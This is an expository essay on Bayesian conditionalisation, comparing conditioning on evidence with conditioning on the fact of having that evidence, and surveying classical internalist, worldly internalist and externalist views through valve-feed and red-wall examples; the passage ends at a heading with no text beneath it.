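# Internalist and externalist conditionalisation on evidence, and updating on inputs that may be spoofed

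## Conditionalisation and the two propositions an agent can condition on

Conditionalisation is the standard Bayesian rule for how an agent should change its degrees of belief when it receives evidence. To use it, the agent needs a proposition to serve as its evidence, and there are often two candidates. Suppose a human operator or a monitoring program reads "the valve is closed" on a data feed from an industrial plant. The agent could condition on the proposition that the valve is closed, or on the proposition that the feed shows those words. Since a broken sensor could make the feed show them while the valve is open, the second option leaves the agent with some doubt about the valve, while the first leaves it with none.

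The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were in this position on 28 March 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed. The staff did not know that cooling water was pouring out as steam, and they cut back the flow of emergency water to the core. The light on the panel showed only whether the valve had electric power. That power had gone off, and the operators assumed from the light that the valve had shut.

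### Credence and the ratio formula

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Bayesians require an agent's credences to obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives a simple form of these axioms for a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must hold: no possibility has a negative credence, the credences in all of them add up to 1, and the credence in any proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

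Write P for the credences an agent has before some new evidence arrives (its prior). Its credence in a hypothesis h on the supposition that e is true is then

P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e), provided that P(e) is greater than 0.

This is the ratio formula. To conditionalise on e is to adopt these conditional credences as one's new credences, for every proposition h:

P_new(h) = P(h | e).

The agent sets its credence in every possibility incompatible with e to zero and multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. Two possibilities compatible with e keep their old ratio, since e by itself gives no reason to favour either, so an agent that was twice as confident in one as in the other remains so.

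Suppose that the agent at the plant starts with credence .8 that the valve is closed. It thinks that the feed will show "closed" with probability .9 if the valve is closed, and with probability .15 if the valve is open. Multiplying out gives its prior credence in each of four possibilities:

| | Feed shows "closed" | Feed shows "open" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valve closed | .72 | .08 |
| Valve open | .03 | .17 |

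Now the feed shows "closed". If the agent conditions on that fact, it sets the right-hand column to zero. The left-hand column adds up to .75, so its new credence that the valve is closed is .72/.75 = .96. (Bayes's theorem gives the same figure in one line: .9 × .8, divided by .9 × .8 + .15 × .2.)

If the agent conditions instead on the valve being closed, it sets the bottom row to zero. Its credence that the valve is closed goes to 1, and its credence that the feed shows "closed" goes to .72/.80 = .9. The second credence stays below 1 because the display could be faulty even if the valve is closed. A credence of .9 is odd for an agent that can see that the feed shows "closed".

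### Total evidence, e and Ee

An agent that has learned both things should condition on both, which leaves only the top left-hand cell. Bayesians therefore apply conditionalisation to an agent's total new evidence, the single proposition that sums up everything it has just received. An operator who reads "closed" and hears a pressure alarm at the same moment would be wrong to condition only on the reading.

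Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, divides learning into two stages, which need not be separate in time. First the agent receives a proposition from the world, without inferring it from anything. Then the agent revises its beliefs in response, and may draw further conclusions. Someone who learns in the first stage that Gabe is at the party may conclude in the second that his partner Henry is there too. Conditionalisation belongs to the second stage. It presupposes an answer to which proposition the agent received in the first, and that is what is in dispute in the valve example.

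Two pieces of notation keep the alternatives apart. Let e be the proposition that is the agent's total new evidence, and let Ee be the proposition that e is the agent's total new evidence. If e is "the valve is closed", then Ee is "this agent's total new evidence is that the valve is closed". The subject of e is a valve and the subject of Ee is the agent, so either could be true without the other. A valve can be closed while nobody is watching the feed. Whether an agent can have e as its evidence while the valve is open depends on whether evidence can be false, and philosophers disagree about that. (The notation follows Littlejohn and Dutant (2021), in *Even if it might not be true, evidence cannot be false*; Schoenfield writes L(P) for the same idea.)

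With e and Ee in hand there are two possible rules for an agent that receives e:

- Conditionalisation: P_new(h) = P(h | e).
- Metaconditionalisation: P_new(h) = P(h | Ee).

*Accurate Updating* (Schultheis 2025) compares the two rules. It credits the name "metaconditionalization" to Nilanjan Das and the rule itself to Matthias Hild, who called it auto-epistemic conditionalization. Schoenfield calls it conditionalization*. A defender of metaconditionalisation can grant that the agent's evidence is e rather than Ee, and still hold that the right response to e is to condition on the fact of having received it.

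Both rules are also best understood as plans. In *Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018), the agent decides in advance, for each proposition e it might receive, which credences it will adopt if e turns out to be its total evidence. Conditionalisation is the plan of adopting P(· | e) for each such e, where the dot stands for whatever proposition the agent is considering. If the rules are treated as plans, an agent can compare them before it looks at the feed, using only its prior credences.

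### Uncertain evidence and Jeffrey's rule

After conditioning on e an agent is certain of e, because P(e | e) = 1. Some experiences do not seem to warrant certainty in anything very specific. An operator who glimpses the feed through steam may become more confident that it shows "closed" without becoming sure. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in the 1960s that such an experience changes the agent's credences across a range of propositions without making any one of them certain. For the simplest range, e and its negation, his rule is

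P_new(h) = P(h | e) × q + P(h | not-e) × (1 − q),

where q is the agent's new credence in e. When q is 1 the right-hand term disappears and the rule is ordinary conditionalisation.

In the valve example, let e be the proposition that the feed shows "closed". The agent's credence that the valve is closed is .96 given e, and .08/.25 = .32 given not-e. If the glimpse leaves it with credence .9 in e, its new credence that the valve is closed is .96 × .9 + .32 × .1 = .896. The formula does not fix q, so the agent needs a further account of why a glimpse through steam should lead it to .9 rather than .7. Giving that account raises a version of the dispute over e and Ee again.

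### Measuring how far credences are from the truth

Philosophers often compare updating rules by how close to the truth each rule would leave an agent's credences. The most common measure of this is the Brier score, which assigns the value 1 to a true proposition and 0 to a false one. The inaccuracy of a credence is the squared difference between the credence and that value. A credence of .8 in a true proposition scores (1 − .8)² = .04, and the same credence in a false proposition scores .8² = .64. Lower scores are better, and squaring the difference penalises confident errors heavily.

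An agent that does not know whether the proposition is true cannot work out its actual score, but it can work out an expected one. For a whole set of credences C, Schultheis defines the expected inaccuracy as the inaccuracy of C in each possible world, weighted by the credence the agent gives to that world:

Expected inaccuracy of C = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × I(C, w).

Before the agent at the plant reads the feed, its credence that the valve is closed is .8. It expects that credence to have an inaccuracy of .8 × .04 + .2 × .64 = .16. It expects a credence of 1 to have an inaccuracy of .8 × 0 + .2 × 1 = .20, and a credence of .6 to have the same. In general, an agent with credence p expects a credence of x to have an inaccuracy of (x − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when x equals p.

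Measures with this property are called strictly proper. An agent that uses one never expects to do better by changing its credences without new information. Schultheis gives this as the usual reason for requiring strict propriety, since a rational agent should be doing as well as it can by its own estimate. The Brier score is one of several strictly proper measures.

The same method applies to updating rules as well as to sets of credences. For each situation it might be in, the agent works out which credences the rule would give it and how inaccurate they would be. It then averages these inaccuracies, weighting each by its prior credence in that situation. To do this, the agent must track both what evidence it would receive in each situation and what would be true there.

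### A wall that looks red

Much of the literature uses an example simpler than a valve. An agent looks at a wall that looks red. In the good case, the wall is red and the light is white. In the bad case, the wall is white and a red lamp is shining on it. Gallow and Schwarz, in *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*, both use a version of this example, and Schwarz stipulates that the agent cannot tell the two cases apart by looking or reflecting.

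Suppose the agent's prior credence is .9 in the good case and .1 in the bad case. These are the only possibilities it considers, and the wall looks red in both, so it is certain before looking that the wall will look red. (The two figures can be read as its credences after setting aside all the walls that would not look red.) The agent also knows about the lamp and has not been deceived about how often such lamps turn up. Its only difficulty is that it cannot tell whether one is shining now.

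Philosophers hold three different positions on what the agent's evidence is. Two of them depend on the notion of internal duplicates, agents who have exactly the same experiences, apparent memories and other inner states, even if their surroundings differ. The agent in the good case and the agent in the bad case are internal duplicates.

- Classical internalism is the view that evidence consists of experiences, or of truths about them, which internal duplicates share, so that in both cases the agent's evidence is its experience of a red-looking wall.
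- Worldly internalism is the view that internal duplicates share the same evidence and that this evidence includes propositions about the environment, so that "the wall is red" can be the agent's evidence in both cases and is false in the bad one.
- Externalism, in the sense that matters for updating, is the view that an agent can have total evidence e without that evidence entailing Ee, as when the agent in the bad case lacks the evidence that the wall is red and yet has nothing to rule out that it has it.

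"Internalism" has two uses in this literature. Littlejohn and Dutant apply it to the thesis that internal duplicates have the same evidence. Gallow and Schultheis apply it to the thesis that an agent's evidence always entails what its total evidence is, and they call the denial of that thesis externalism. Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, similarly describes externalists as those who hold that one can sometimes be rationally uncertain of what one's evidence is. Someone can be an internalist in the first sense but not the second. A worldly internalist holds that duplicates share their evidence, and could consistently add that this evidence sometimes fails to entail Ee, since "the wall is red" does not, on its face, entail anything about what anyone's evidence is.

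### When the two updates differ

Schoenfield proves that conditioning on e and conditioning on Ee give the same results only for an agent that is certain, of each proposition it might receive as its total evidence, that it receives the proposition if and only if the proposition is true. An agent can lack this certainty because it thinks that e could be true without its receiving e, or that it could receive e without e being true.

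Schoenfield illustrates the former with a radio. Someone about to switch it on thinks she may learn that it is raining in Singapore. But it might be raining there even if all she hears is static, so for her the proposition that it is raining differs from the proposition that she learns it is raining. Retreating to the more cautious proposition that the radio is reporting rain does not obviously help, since a station can broadcast the report while her set picks up only static. Similarly, in the plant, a feed can show "closed" while the agent watching it misreads the line. The proposition that the feed shows "closed" is safer than the proposition that the valve is closed, but it is still about something outside the agent.

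If evidence can be false, the red wall example shows the other kind of gap. Suppose the agent receives e, "the wall is red", as its total evidence in both the good case and the bad case. Conditioning on e raises its credence that the wall is red from .9 to 1. But Ee is true in both cases, so conditioning on Ee rules out neither, and the agent's credence stays at .9.

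## Classical internalism, on which the evidence is the experience or message itself

Classical internalists hold that the agent in front of the red-looking wall receives only its experience as evidence. In both the good case and the bad case, its evidence is therefore true and its credence that the wall is red is .9. Similarly, an agent that reads messages can treat the arrival of certain words as its evidence and leave open whether the words are true.

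### Agents who are alike on the inside

The main argument for the view starts from what seems fair to a deceived agent. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) hold that if two possible people are exactly alike mentally, the same beliefs are justified for them to the same extent. They support this with pairs of examples. In one, Bob and Ray are sitting in an air-conditioned hotel lobby, and both believe, on the basis of yesterday's newspaper forecast, that it is very warm today. Bob then goes outside and feels the heat, and his belief becomes better justified than Ray's. The temperature outside was the same for both throughout, so the change in Bob's mind made the difference.

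Another pair of examples involves Hilary, a brain in a vat whose captors have given him a false memory of eating oatmeal for breakfast. His belief that he ate oatmeal is poorly justified if the memory is faint and the meal strikes him as out of character, but well justified, though still false, if the memory is vivid and the meal typical of him. Feldman and Conee generalise that whatever improves someone's justification either brings an outside fact into the mind or changes only something within it. They admit that a few examples cannot prove this.

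In *Evidentialism* (1985), the same two philosophers had argued that the quality of a believer's evidence determines how well justified the belief is. If a deceived agent and its undeceived twin are equally justified, then the simplest explanation is that they have the same evidence. Littlejohn and Dutant, who trace the idea to a 1984 paper by Stewart Cohen, remark that it is harder to see why the twins would be equally rational if their evidence differed greatly. The inference is not conclusive, however, since two different bodies of evidence can support the same credence. It also leaves open what the shared evidence is, since worldly internalists accept the argument too.

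Whether two agents are "exactly alike mentally" depends on which states count as mental. Byrne, in *Smithies's Mentalism and E=K*, points out that someone who takes a person's evidence to be whatever she knows, and knowing to be a mental state, could also accept that justification depends only on mental states. Knowing is a factive state, meaning that nobody can know something false. If factive states count, the agent in the good case may know that the wall is red while its twin does not, and the two are no longer mentally alike. Classical internalists therefore restrict evidence to non-factive states, such as its looking to someone as if the wall is red. In *Evidentialism and Epistemic Justification*, Kevin McCain takes evidence to consist solely of non-factive mental states that represent the world as being a certain way. Declan Smithies gives the central role to conscious experience.

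On this view, a belief can be justified even if it came from an unreliable source that the agent has forgotten. In Alvin Goldman's example, which Feldman and Conee discuss, Sally believes that broccoli is healthy. She read this in the *National Inquirer*, which Goldman takes to be unreliable, but she no longer remembers the source and knows that she is usually careful about sources. Goldman denies that her belief is justified. Feldman and Conee reply that it is justified but is not knowledge, because she is right only by luck. They compare it with her belief about peas, which she got from the *New York Times*, a source she has also forgotten. From her present point of view the two beliefs are on a par, and it would be unreasonable to give up one and keep the other. This seems right about Sally's present reasoning, but it also means that an agent can make a belief better justified by losing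 the record of its source.

### Updating on the experience

An experience is not a proposition, and conditionalisation needs one. Following Littlejohn and Dutant, let p be the proposition that the wall is red and Vp the proposition that the agent has a visual experience as of the wall being red. The classical internalist's update is then

P_new(p) = P(p | Vp).

Because the agent in the red wall example was certain beforehand that the wall would look red, the update changed nothing. To see the rule do some work, put back the walls that would not have looked red. Suppose that before looking, the agent has these credences:

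| | Credence before looking | Credence after the wall looks red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red wall, white light | .45 | .90 |
| White wall, red lamp | .05 | .10 |
| White wall, white light | .50 | 0 |

Conditioning on Vp rules out the bottom row. The agent's credence that the wall is red doubles, so the experience is strong evidence for p even though it does not entail p. The agent's credence that the wall only looks red because of a lamp also doubles.

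For a classical internalist, conditionalisation and metaconditionalisation give the same result here. The evidence e is Vp, and the agent has that evidence exactly when it has the experience. If the agent is certain of this, P(· | Vp) equals P(· | Ee).

Schoenfield divides the requirements for this certainty into two conditions. Factivity requires the agent to be certain that whatever it receives as evidence is true. Partitionality requires that the propositions it might receive exclude one another and cover all the possibilities. An agent could not receive Vp as evidence without having the experience, so factivity is satisfied. To satisfy partitionality, the evidence has to describe the agent's whole experience. "The wall looks red" and "the wall looks red and uneven" can both be true, so an agent that might receive either one as its total evidence would violate partitionality.

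A strict classical internalist would have to say that the agent's evidence in the valve example is only that it seems to see the word "closed", because the agent could misread the feed.

### Trusting experience before having any

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that deceptive lamps are rare. Littlejohn and Dutant ask why P(p | Vp) should be high. An agent can learn how common red lamps are by checking other walls, but checking only gives it more experiences, and it needs some prior trust in those.

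Before the agent looked, the red wall was nine times as probable as the white wall under a red lamp, and it still was afterwards, because the agent expected the same experience in either case. No experience can change the ratio between two hypotheses that predict it equally well. If a hypothesis of total deception predicts every experience the agent will ever have as well as the hypothesis of an honest world does, the agent can never gather evidence that favours one over the other, and its relative confidence in them must come from its prior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sceptic about the external world attacks at this point, by denying that a person's present experiences favour her ordinary beliefs over the sceptical alternatives.

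Some internalists answer that no prior trust is needed. Michael Huemer, in *Evidence Is Seemings*, holds that all justification derives from how things seem to a person. On that view, the wall's looking red might justify the belief that it is red, even if the agent had no earlier reason to think that looks are reliable. This view fits badly with conditionalisation. The experience raised the agent's credence in the lamp from .05 to .10, so it cannot justify the agent's belief that there is no lamp. An agent that conditionalises must already have been at least .9 confident that there was no lamp before it looked.

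Another reply is that a belief fits the evidence when it is the best explanation of it, which is one of several accounts of fit that Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* lists. A red wall might explain why the wall looks red better than a hidden lamp does, perhaps because it is a simpler explanation. But in Bayesian terms, an explanation that predicts the experience no better than its rival can end up more probable only if it has a higher prior, so the reply amounts to a proposal about which priors are reasonable. That proposal may be good, but it still needs some argument that the world is likely to be simple in the relevant way.

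Feldman and Conee would deny that the agent must supply that argument. William Alston had objected that if only internal things can justify beliefs, then a believer should be able to tell which of them justify which beliefs, and few people can. Feldman and Conee reject this extra requirement and hold that having the evidence can be enough. So an agent can be rational in having a high P(p | Vp) without being able to defend it, although philosophers still need to explain why it is rational. Littlejohn and Dutant argue that worldly internalists need to explain much the same thing. If they are right, the problem is no reason to prefer worldly internalism.

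### Whether anyone reasons from their own experience

Juan Comesaña and Matthew McGrath, whose 2016 paper Littlejohn and Dutant discuss, object that we rarely if ever form perceptual beliefs on the basis of considerations about our own mental states. People looking at a tomato usually think about the tomato rather than their experience of it. A belief is well founded only if the believer has good evidence for it and believes it because of that evidence. If the evidence for "there is a tomato" is a fact about the believer's experience, and nobody bases the belief on that fact, then ordinary perceptual beliefs are not well founded.

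McCain's account suggests answering that people base these beliefs on the experiences themselves, not on propositions about them. Someone in pain can respond to the pain without first thinking "I am having an experience of pain". Littlejohn and Dutant consider the objection serious but, for this reason, not decisive. In *Propositionalism and McCain's Evidentialism*, Kvanvig still finds it puzzling how believing on the basis of an experience can be intelligible if the experience is a state and not a proposition.

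The answer only partly works for updating. An agent could set its credence in p to P(p | Vp) whenever it has the experience, without thinking about the experience. But conditioning on Vp also raises its credence in Vp to 1, and an agent that has never considered its own experiences has no credence in Vp to raise. Schoenfield makes a related point about small children, who seem to learn from the world before they have the concepts to think about their experience.

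### Whether agents always know their own experience

Classical internalism is appealing partly because an agent seems to have better access to its experiences than to walls and lamps. In *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, Smithies calls a condition luminous if, whenever it obtains, a person is in a position to know that it does, and transparent if she is always in a position to know whether it obtains. If evidence must be transparent, then factive states such as knowing or seeing that the wall is red cannot determine what an agent's evidence is, since the agent in the bad case cannot tell that it lacks those states.

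Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), argues that hardly anything is luminous, including experiences. In his example, a person feels freezing at dawn and hot by noon, but warms up so slowly that she cannot notice the change from one millisecond to the next. She attends carefully all morning to how cold she feels.

1. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Then at every moment when she feels cold, she knows that she does, since she is attending to the question.
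2. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. Otherwise she would be almost as confident a millisecond later, when it was false, and her confidence now would be too unreliable to count as knowledge.
3. She feels cold at dawn. By step 1 she knows it, and by step 2 she feels cold a millisecond after dawn.
4. Repeating step 3 for each millisecond of the morning, she feels cold at noon.
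5. But at noon she feels hot, so the assumption in step 1 or the principle in step 2 is false.

Williamson keeps the principle and gives up luminosity. The same reasoning would apply to a wall whose look shifts gradually from red to orange.

Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, replies that the argument must assume that a person's condition and her beliefs about it can diverge radically even after ideal reflection. Defenders of luminosity deny this. If feeling cold partly consists in believing that one feels cold, her confidence might disappear at the same moment as the feeling, and step 2 would lose its support. Srinivasan (2013), in *The Fragile Estate*, defends Williamson and treats the dispute as largely empirical. Smithies grants that the argument may succeed against the kind of transparency that concerns the beliefs people are able to form, but denies that it works against the kind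 that concerns what they have justification to believe. Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, suggests that mental events and processes might be luminous even if mental states are not.

These replies have some force for a theory of ideal updating, because an ideally rational agent may not have the limits that step 2 relies on. They help less with an agent that has to tell very similar inputs apart.

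Conditioning on one's evidence and conditioning on the fact that it is one's total evidence can give different credences. Suppose that the listener in Schoenfield's radio example hears a reporter with a British accent announce that it is raining in Singapore. The accent is a feature of her experience, but she may not notice it. Suppose also that she thinks half of such reports come in a British accent and that she notices the accent 80 per cent of the time when it is there. Otherwise, her total evidence is just that she hears a report of rain. This time she does not notice an accent. If she conditions on hearing a report of rain, her credence that the reporter had a British accent stays at .5. If she conditions on the fact that this was her total evidence, her credence drops to .1/.6, or about .17, because she would probably have noticed a British accent if there had been one.

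The rules disagree even though her evidence is true and concerns only her own experience. Schoenfield concludes that luminosity is not enough to make them agree. A rational agent would also have to be certain in advance that she will learn every learnable truth about her experience and will directly learn nothing else. A classical internalist could instead include in the evidence the fact that the agent noticed nothing further. Both rules then give .17, but this makes Ee part of e by stipulation and requires agents always to register the limits of what they noticed.

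### Otte's argument that conditionalisation is an externalist requirement

In *A Problem with Bayesian Conditionalization*, Otte (2006) argues that internalists should not regard conditionalisation as a requirement of rationality. The rule applies only when the evidence e contains all and only the beliefs that experience changed directly. Every other belief must then change in response to e. An agent therefore can't know whether she is following the rule unless she knows which of her beliefs come straight from experience and which come from other beliefs, and Otte thinks that people generally cannot tell. He reports that when he tried this while lost on a dirt road in Joshua Tree, he could not find a single belief that he was confident rested only on his other beliefs.

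Otte's main example is Al, a rock climber and recent convert to Bayesianism. Al thinks that if his route reaches a certain kind of fork, it has a .2 probability of going left. He reaches such a fork, sees a horrendous-looking crack on the right, and becomes .9 confident that the route goes left. This new credence rests only on his other beliefs, so conditionalisation requires .2. But Al rationally, though mistakenly, believes that the credence comes directly from experience, and conditionalisation does not apply to credences that do. Otte concludes that Al is rational to stay at .9 and would be irrational to go to .2.

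Otte also tries to write an internalist version of the rule. One version applies only if the agent is certain which beliefs experience changed, but people are seldom certain of that, so it requires very little. Another tells the agent to condition on everything that has just become certain, which wrongly constrains beliefs that experience raised only part of the way to certainty. A third relies on the agent's rational beliefs about where her beliefs came from, but she would then need rational beliefs about where those came from, and so on.

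The example is less damaging to classical internalism than to the general idea of managing one's beliefs by introspection. A classical internalist can say that Al's evidence is his whole experience, including how the crack looked, and that his credence should equal his prior credence conditional on that experience. Al's theory about where his credence came from would not exempt it from this requirement. Feldman and Conee's form of internalism does not require him to have access to the origin of his beliefs either, though it leaves unclear whether the causal links between a person's beliefs are part of her mental life.

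Otte considers a similar reply, that a person first records the content of her experience in an observation language and then conditions all her other beliefs on the record. He answers that there is no reason to think humans need such a language to be rational, and that even if they have one, there is no convincing argument that experience directly affects only the beliefs expressed in it. A software agent that stores incoming messages separately from its conclusions fits the proposal better, provided that nobody can tamper with the store.

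## Worldly internalism, on which the evidence is what appears to be so, even if false

Worldly internalists also hold that the agent and its deceived twin have the same evidence, but they take that evidence to be about the wall, so the twin's evidence is false. They accept this because they think people reason from claims about their surroundings, even when those claims are mistaken.

### Three candidates for the evidence

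The view's main defenders are Juan Comesaña, Matthew McGrath and Mark Schroeder. They disagree about which proposition about the wall is the agent's evidence.

Comesaña and McGrath, in *Perceptual Reasons*, favour "the wall looks red". They treat a look as a property of the thing seen, not of anyone's experience. As J. L. Austin remarked, someone who says that petrol looks like water is describing petrol, not himself. Petrol would still look like water if nobody saw it.

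Comesaña's *Being Rational and Being Right* (2020) takes the evidence to be what the experience presents, which in this case is "the wall is red". He calls this view Experientialism. *Evidence, experience and decision* quotes the book's definition, on which our empirical evidence is whatever experience gives us basic (non-inferential) justification to believe. In *The Epistemology of Rational Candy*, a 3:16 AM interview about the book, Comesaña adds that the experience must be undefeated, meaning that the agent is not aware of anything that casts doubt on it, such as a report that someone has been installing red lamps.

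Schroeder's candidate for the evidence is "I see that the wall is red". Nobody can see that a wall is red unless it is red, so the agent in the bad case only seems to see this, and its evidence is false. Grzankowski and Schroeder (2023), in *Sensory Modality and Perceptual Reasons*, call this the Apparent Factive Attitude view. They describe the evidence as world-implicating but non-factive, meaning it entails something about the outside world but can be false.

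All three propositions are true in the good case. The agent began with credence .9 that the wall is red, and conditioning on them has these results:

| Evidence e | True in the bad case? | New credence that the wall is red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wall looks red | Yes | .9 |
| The wall is red | No | 1 |
| I see that the wall is red | No | 1 |

The top row assumes that a white wall under a red lamp looks the same as a red wall, which Comesaña and McGrath leave open. Even on that assumption, "the wall looks red" can be false if the agent's perception is at fault. Suppose the agent has credence .90 in a red wall, .08 in a white wall under a red lamp, and .02 in a white wall in white light that seems red only because someone has drugged the agent. Conditioning on "the wall looks red" rules out the drug and raises the agent's credence in a red wall to .90/.98, or about .92. The agent would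 have had the same experience if drugged, so it has become certain that there was no drug without having any experience that counts against the drug.

The other two candidates differ if the wall might be red and also lit by a red lamp. The agent would then have taken the wall to be red whatever its colour, so the agent arguably does not see that the wall is red. This possibility is therefore ruled out by conditioning on "I see that the wall is red", but not by conditioning on "the wall is red".

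Under worldly internalism, the content of a message is not automatically evidence. The operators at Three Mile Island looked at a light on a panel and inferred that the valve was closed. On Comesaña's definition, their evidence was about the light, unless reading a familiar instrument can justify beliefs about the valve without inference.

### Why the evidence might be about the wall

Comesaña and McGrath argue from the case of Mary, who sees a tomato and believes that there is a tomato in front of her. In a matching bad case, she is looking at a wax tomato. They hold that her belief is equally justified in both cases and based on the same thing, so she must have the same reason for it. But any truth about her surroundings that might be this reason is false in some bad case. The object is not a tomato if it is wax, it may not even look like one if Mary has taken a drug, and there is no object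 if she is hallucinating. A reason that she has in every such case must therefore either be about her experience or be capable of being false.

They choose false reasons over facts about experience because they doubt that such facts are strong enough. A reason to believe something must count in favour of it, and a fact about how Mary's experience feels seems to have the wrong subject matter to count in favour of anything about tomatoes. A reliable connection between the experience and the tomatoes would not be enough. Suppose someone passes a man named Ted every morning but has never learned his name. Her experience of seeing him is reliably connected to his being called Ted, but she has no reason to believe that he is. Comesaña makes a similar point in the 3:16 AM interview. If he thinks that his cat has allergies because she is scratching, his evidence is that she is scratching, since facts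 about what he believes have no direct bearing on the cat's health.

The subject-matter argument is weaker in a Bayesian setting, where e supports h if P(h | e) is greater than P(h), whatever the two propositions are about. When the agent's prior included walls that would not have looked red, having the experience raised its credence in a red wall from .45 to .90, because its prior credences already linked experiences to walls. Mary could state that link as a premise about the reliability of her experience, but Comesaña and McGrath object that people do not base their beliefs on such premises and would find them hard to justify. Their own view also needs a link, because "this looks a certain way" supports "this is a tomato" only for someone who knows what tomatoes look like. They accept this and reply that people plainly do know what tomatoes look like. Their link is therefore easier to defend,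 but this does not show that a proposition about experience cannot be evidence.

The other motive is Comesaña and McGrath's objection that people rarely base perceptual beliefs on facts about their own experience. On their view, Mary bases her belief on how the tomato looks and need not think about her own mind.

They hold that a person has a proposition as a reason only if she is justified in believing it. So if Mary based her belief that there is a tomato on there being a tomato, she would already need to be justified in that belief, which is circular. Comesaña's book avoids the circle by distinguishing evidence from what provides it. Seeing the cat scratch directly justifies him in believing that she is scratching, and this proposition then becomes his evidence for further conclusions, such as that she has allergies.

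Hallucinations are a further difficulty for the looks version. If there is no object in front of Mary, the word "this" in "this looks like a tomato" refers to nothing, and she may not be thinking a complete proposition. Comesaña and McGrath consider using "something in front of me looks like a tomato" instead, which would be false but complete. They object that in the good case her belief seems to rest on a thought about that particular tomato. They prefer other answers, for instance that an incomplete thought can give just as much support, or that reasons are types of thought and not propositions. The general proposition would be better for an agent that conditionalises, because the agent needs something it can assign a prior credence to.

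### Being certain in the bad case

If the evidence is "the wall is red", the agent in the bad case becomes certain of something false. Comesaña defends such certainty with an example. Lucas gives Tomás a marble that looks like candy. Nothing seems odd, and Tomás considers no other possibility and acts as if he is being offered candy. Comesaña assumes that this is rational. He also holds that rationality requires people to consider every possibility compatible with their evidence. Tomás's evidence must therefore rule out the marble, so it includes something false.

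A classical internalist can reply that Tomás would usually do the same thing with a credence of .99, since biting a marble is only a little unpleasant and accepting the gift would still be his best option. Comesaña answers that the small doubt could matter if Tomás had different preferences, and that people do not deliberate by weighing such doubts anyway. He is probably right about how people deliberate. But raising the stakes weakens his own example, because if biting a marble would kill Tomás, it is no longer obvious that he can ignore the possibility.

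Schroeder (2021), in *Experientialism Unidealized*, agrees that evidence can be false but denies that people can ignore the same possibilities in every decision. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella this afternoon can ignore the possibility that she will die this morning, since she is justified in believing that she will not. If she also ignores it when deciding whether to start a life insurance policy before lunch, she will put the decision off, and if she repeats this reasoning every half day, she will never buy insurance. Schroeder concludes that believing something disposes a person to ignore the alternatives by default, and that she should sometimes override the default.

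That is a plausible account of belief, but it fits badly with conditioning on "the wall is red". Conditioning gives the agent credence 1 in that proposition, so it expects to gain from betting its life against a penny that the wall is red, and it no longer holds the belief as a default that it could override. Conditionalisation never lowers a credence of 1, so if the agent later hears about the red lamps, it needs some other rule for giving up its earlier evidence. An agent that had conditioned on its experience instead could condition on this news too.

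If the agent knows that its evidence is "the wall is red", and is certain that the wall is red, it can also be certain that its evidence is true. White (2023), in *Evidence and truth*, finds that Comesaña's position tends to lead to this result in general. On that position, false evidence is possible and not very uncommon, yet a person can be rationally sure that she has none at present. It seems unreasonable to Littlejohn and Dutant to be certain that one will never have false evidence while thinking that everyone else might. The red-wall agent's attitude is at least odd, because before looking the agent gives .1 credence to being in the bad case, yet it can foresee that after looking it will give this no credence, whichever case it is in.

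### Whether conditionalisation requires a true proposition

Comesaña assumes that an agent can conditionalise on something false, but some statements of the rule do not allow this. Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, calls a statement of the rule factive if it assumes that the proposition the agent conditions on is true, and non-factive if it allows the proposition to be false. Many standard statements are factive because they require the agent to condition on what it has observed or learned, and an agent cannot learn that a wall is red if the wall is white. Bas van Fraassen's version is non-factive because any proposition to which the agent now gives credence 1 counts as evidence.

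Rescorla prefers non-factive statements because they cover misplaced certainty, in which an agent becomes certain of something false. This can happen wherever people use Bayesian methods. A statistician may update on an incorrect carbon-dating measurement, and a player in an economist's model may be mistaken about what another player did. A factive rule does not constrain how they should revise their other credences. Restricting the rule to propositions about experience would not help much, since scientific data are mostly about things like instruments, prices and fossils, and Rescorla thinks people are arguably fallible about their own minds too.

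His own version adds a condition about causes. Suppose that an agent gives credence .25 to a vase being blue, .25 to its being green and .5 to its being some other colour. In dim light it becomes certain that the vase is blue or green and, at the same time, .99 confident that it is green. If it conditioned on "the vase is blue or green", it would end up with .5 for each colour, which ignores most of what it has seen. Rescorla therefore applies conditionalisation only where the new certainty is the source of all the agent's other changes in credence. (Jeffrey's rule, with a similar condition, covers the vase.)

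If people can rationally become certain of falsehoods, it may seem to follow that their evidence can be false. Littlejohn and Dutant set out an argument of this kind, which Rescorla's discussion suggested to them:

1. In the good case, it is rational to update by conditioning on "the wall is red".
2. Whatever is rational in the good case is also rational in the bad case.
3. If it is rational to condition on a proposition, that proposition is part of one's evidence.
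4. So in the bad case, "the wall is red" is part of the agent's evidence, although it is false.

Rescorla says that conditionalisation is not fundamentally about evidence, and that it applies even to someone who has become certain of e by taking a pill and has gained no evidence for it. The rule requires only that, if this certainty is what changes her other credences, they change in the right way. It does not require her to be certain of e in the first place. His account therefore does not support the claim that whatever one can rationally condition on is evidence.

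Littlejohn and Dutant reject that claim. They suggest that in the bad case the agent's evidence makes it rational to be certain that the wall is red, but doesn't include the proposition that it is. They add that anyone who allows false evidence loses the usual reason for conditioning on evidence, that the agent can count on its being true. An agent who doubts this would, they argue, expect more accurate credences from conditioning on Ee. A classical internalist can reject an earlier step in the argument by denying that even in the good case it is rational to condition on "the wall is red". On her view the agent's evidence supports a credence of only .9 in that proposition.

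### Appearances that contradict one another

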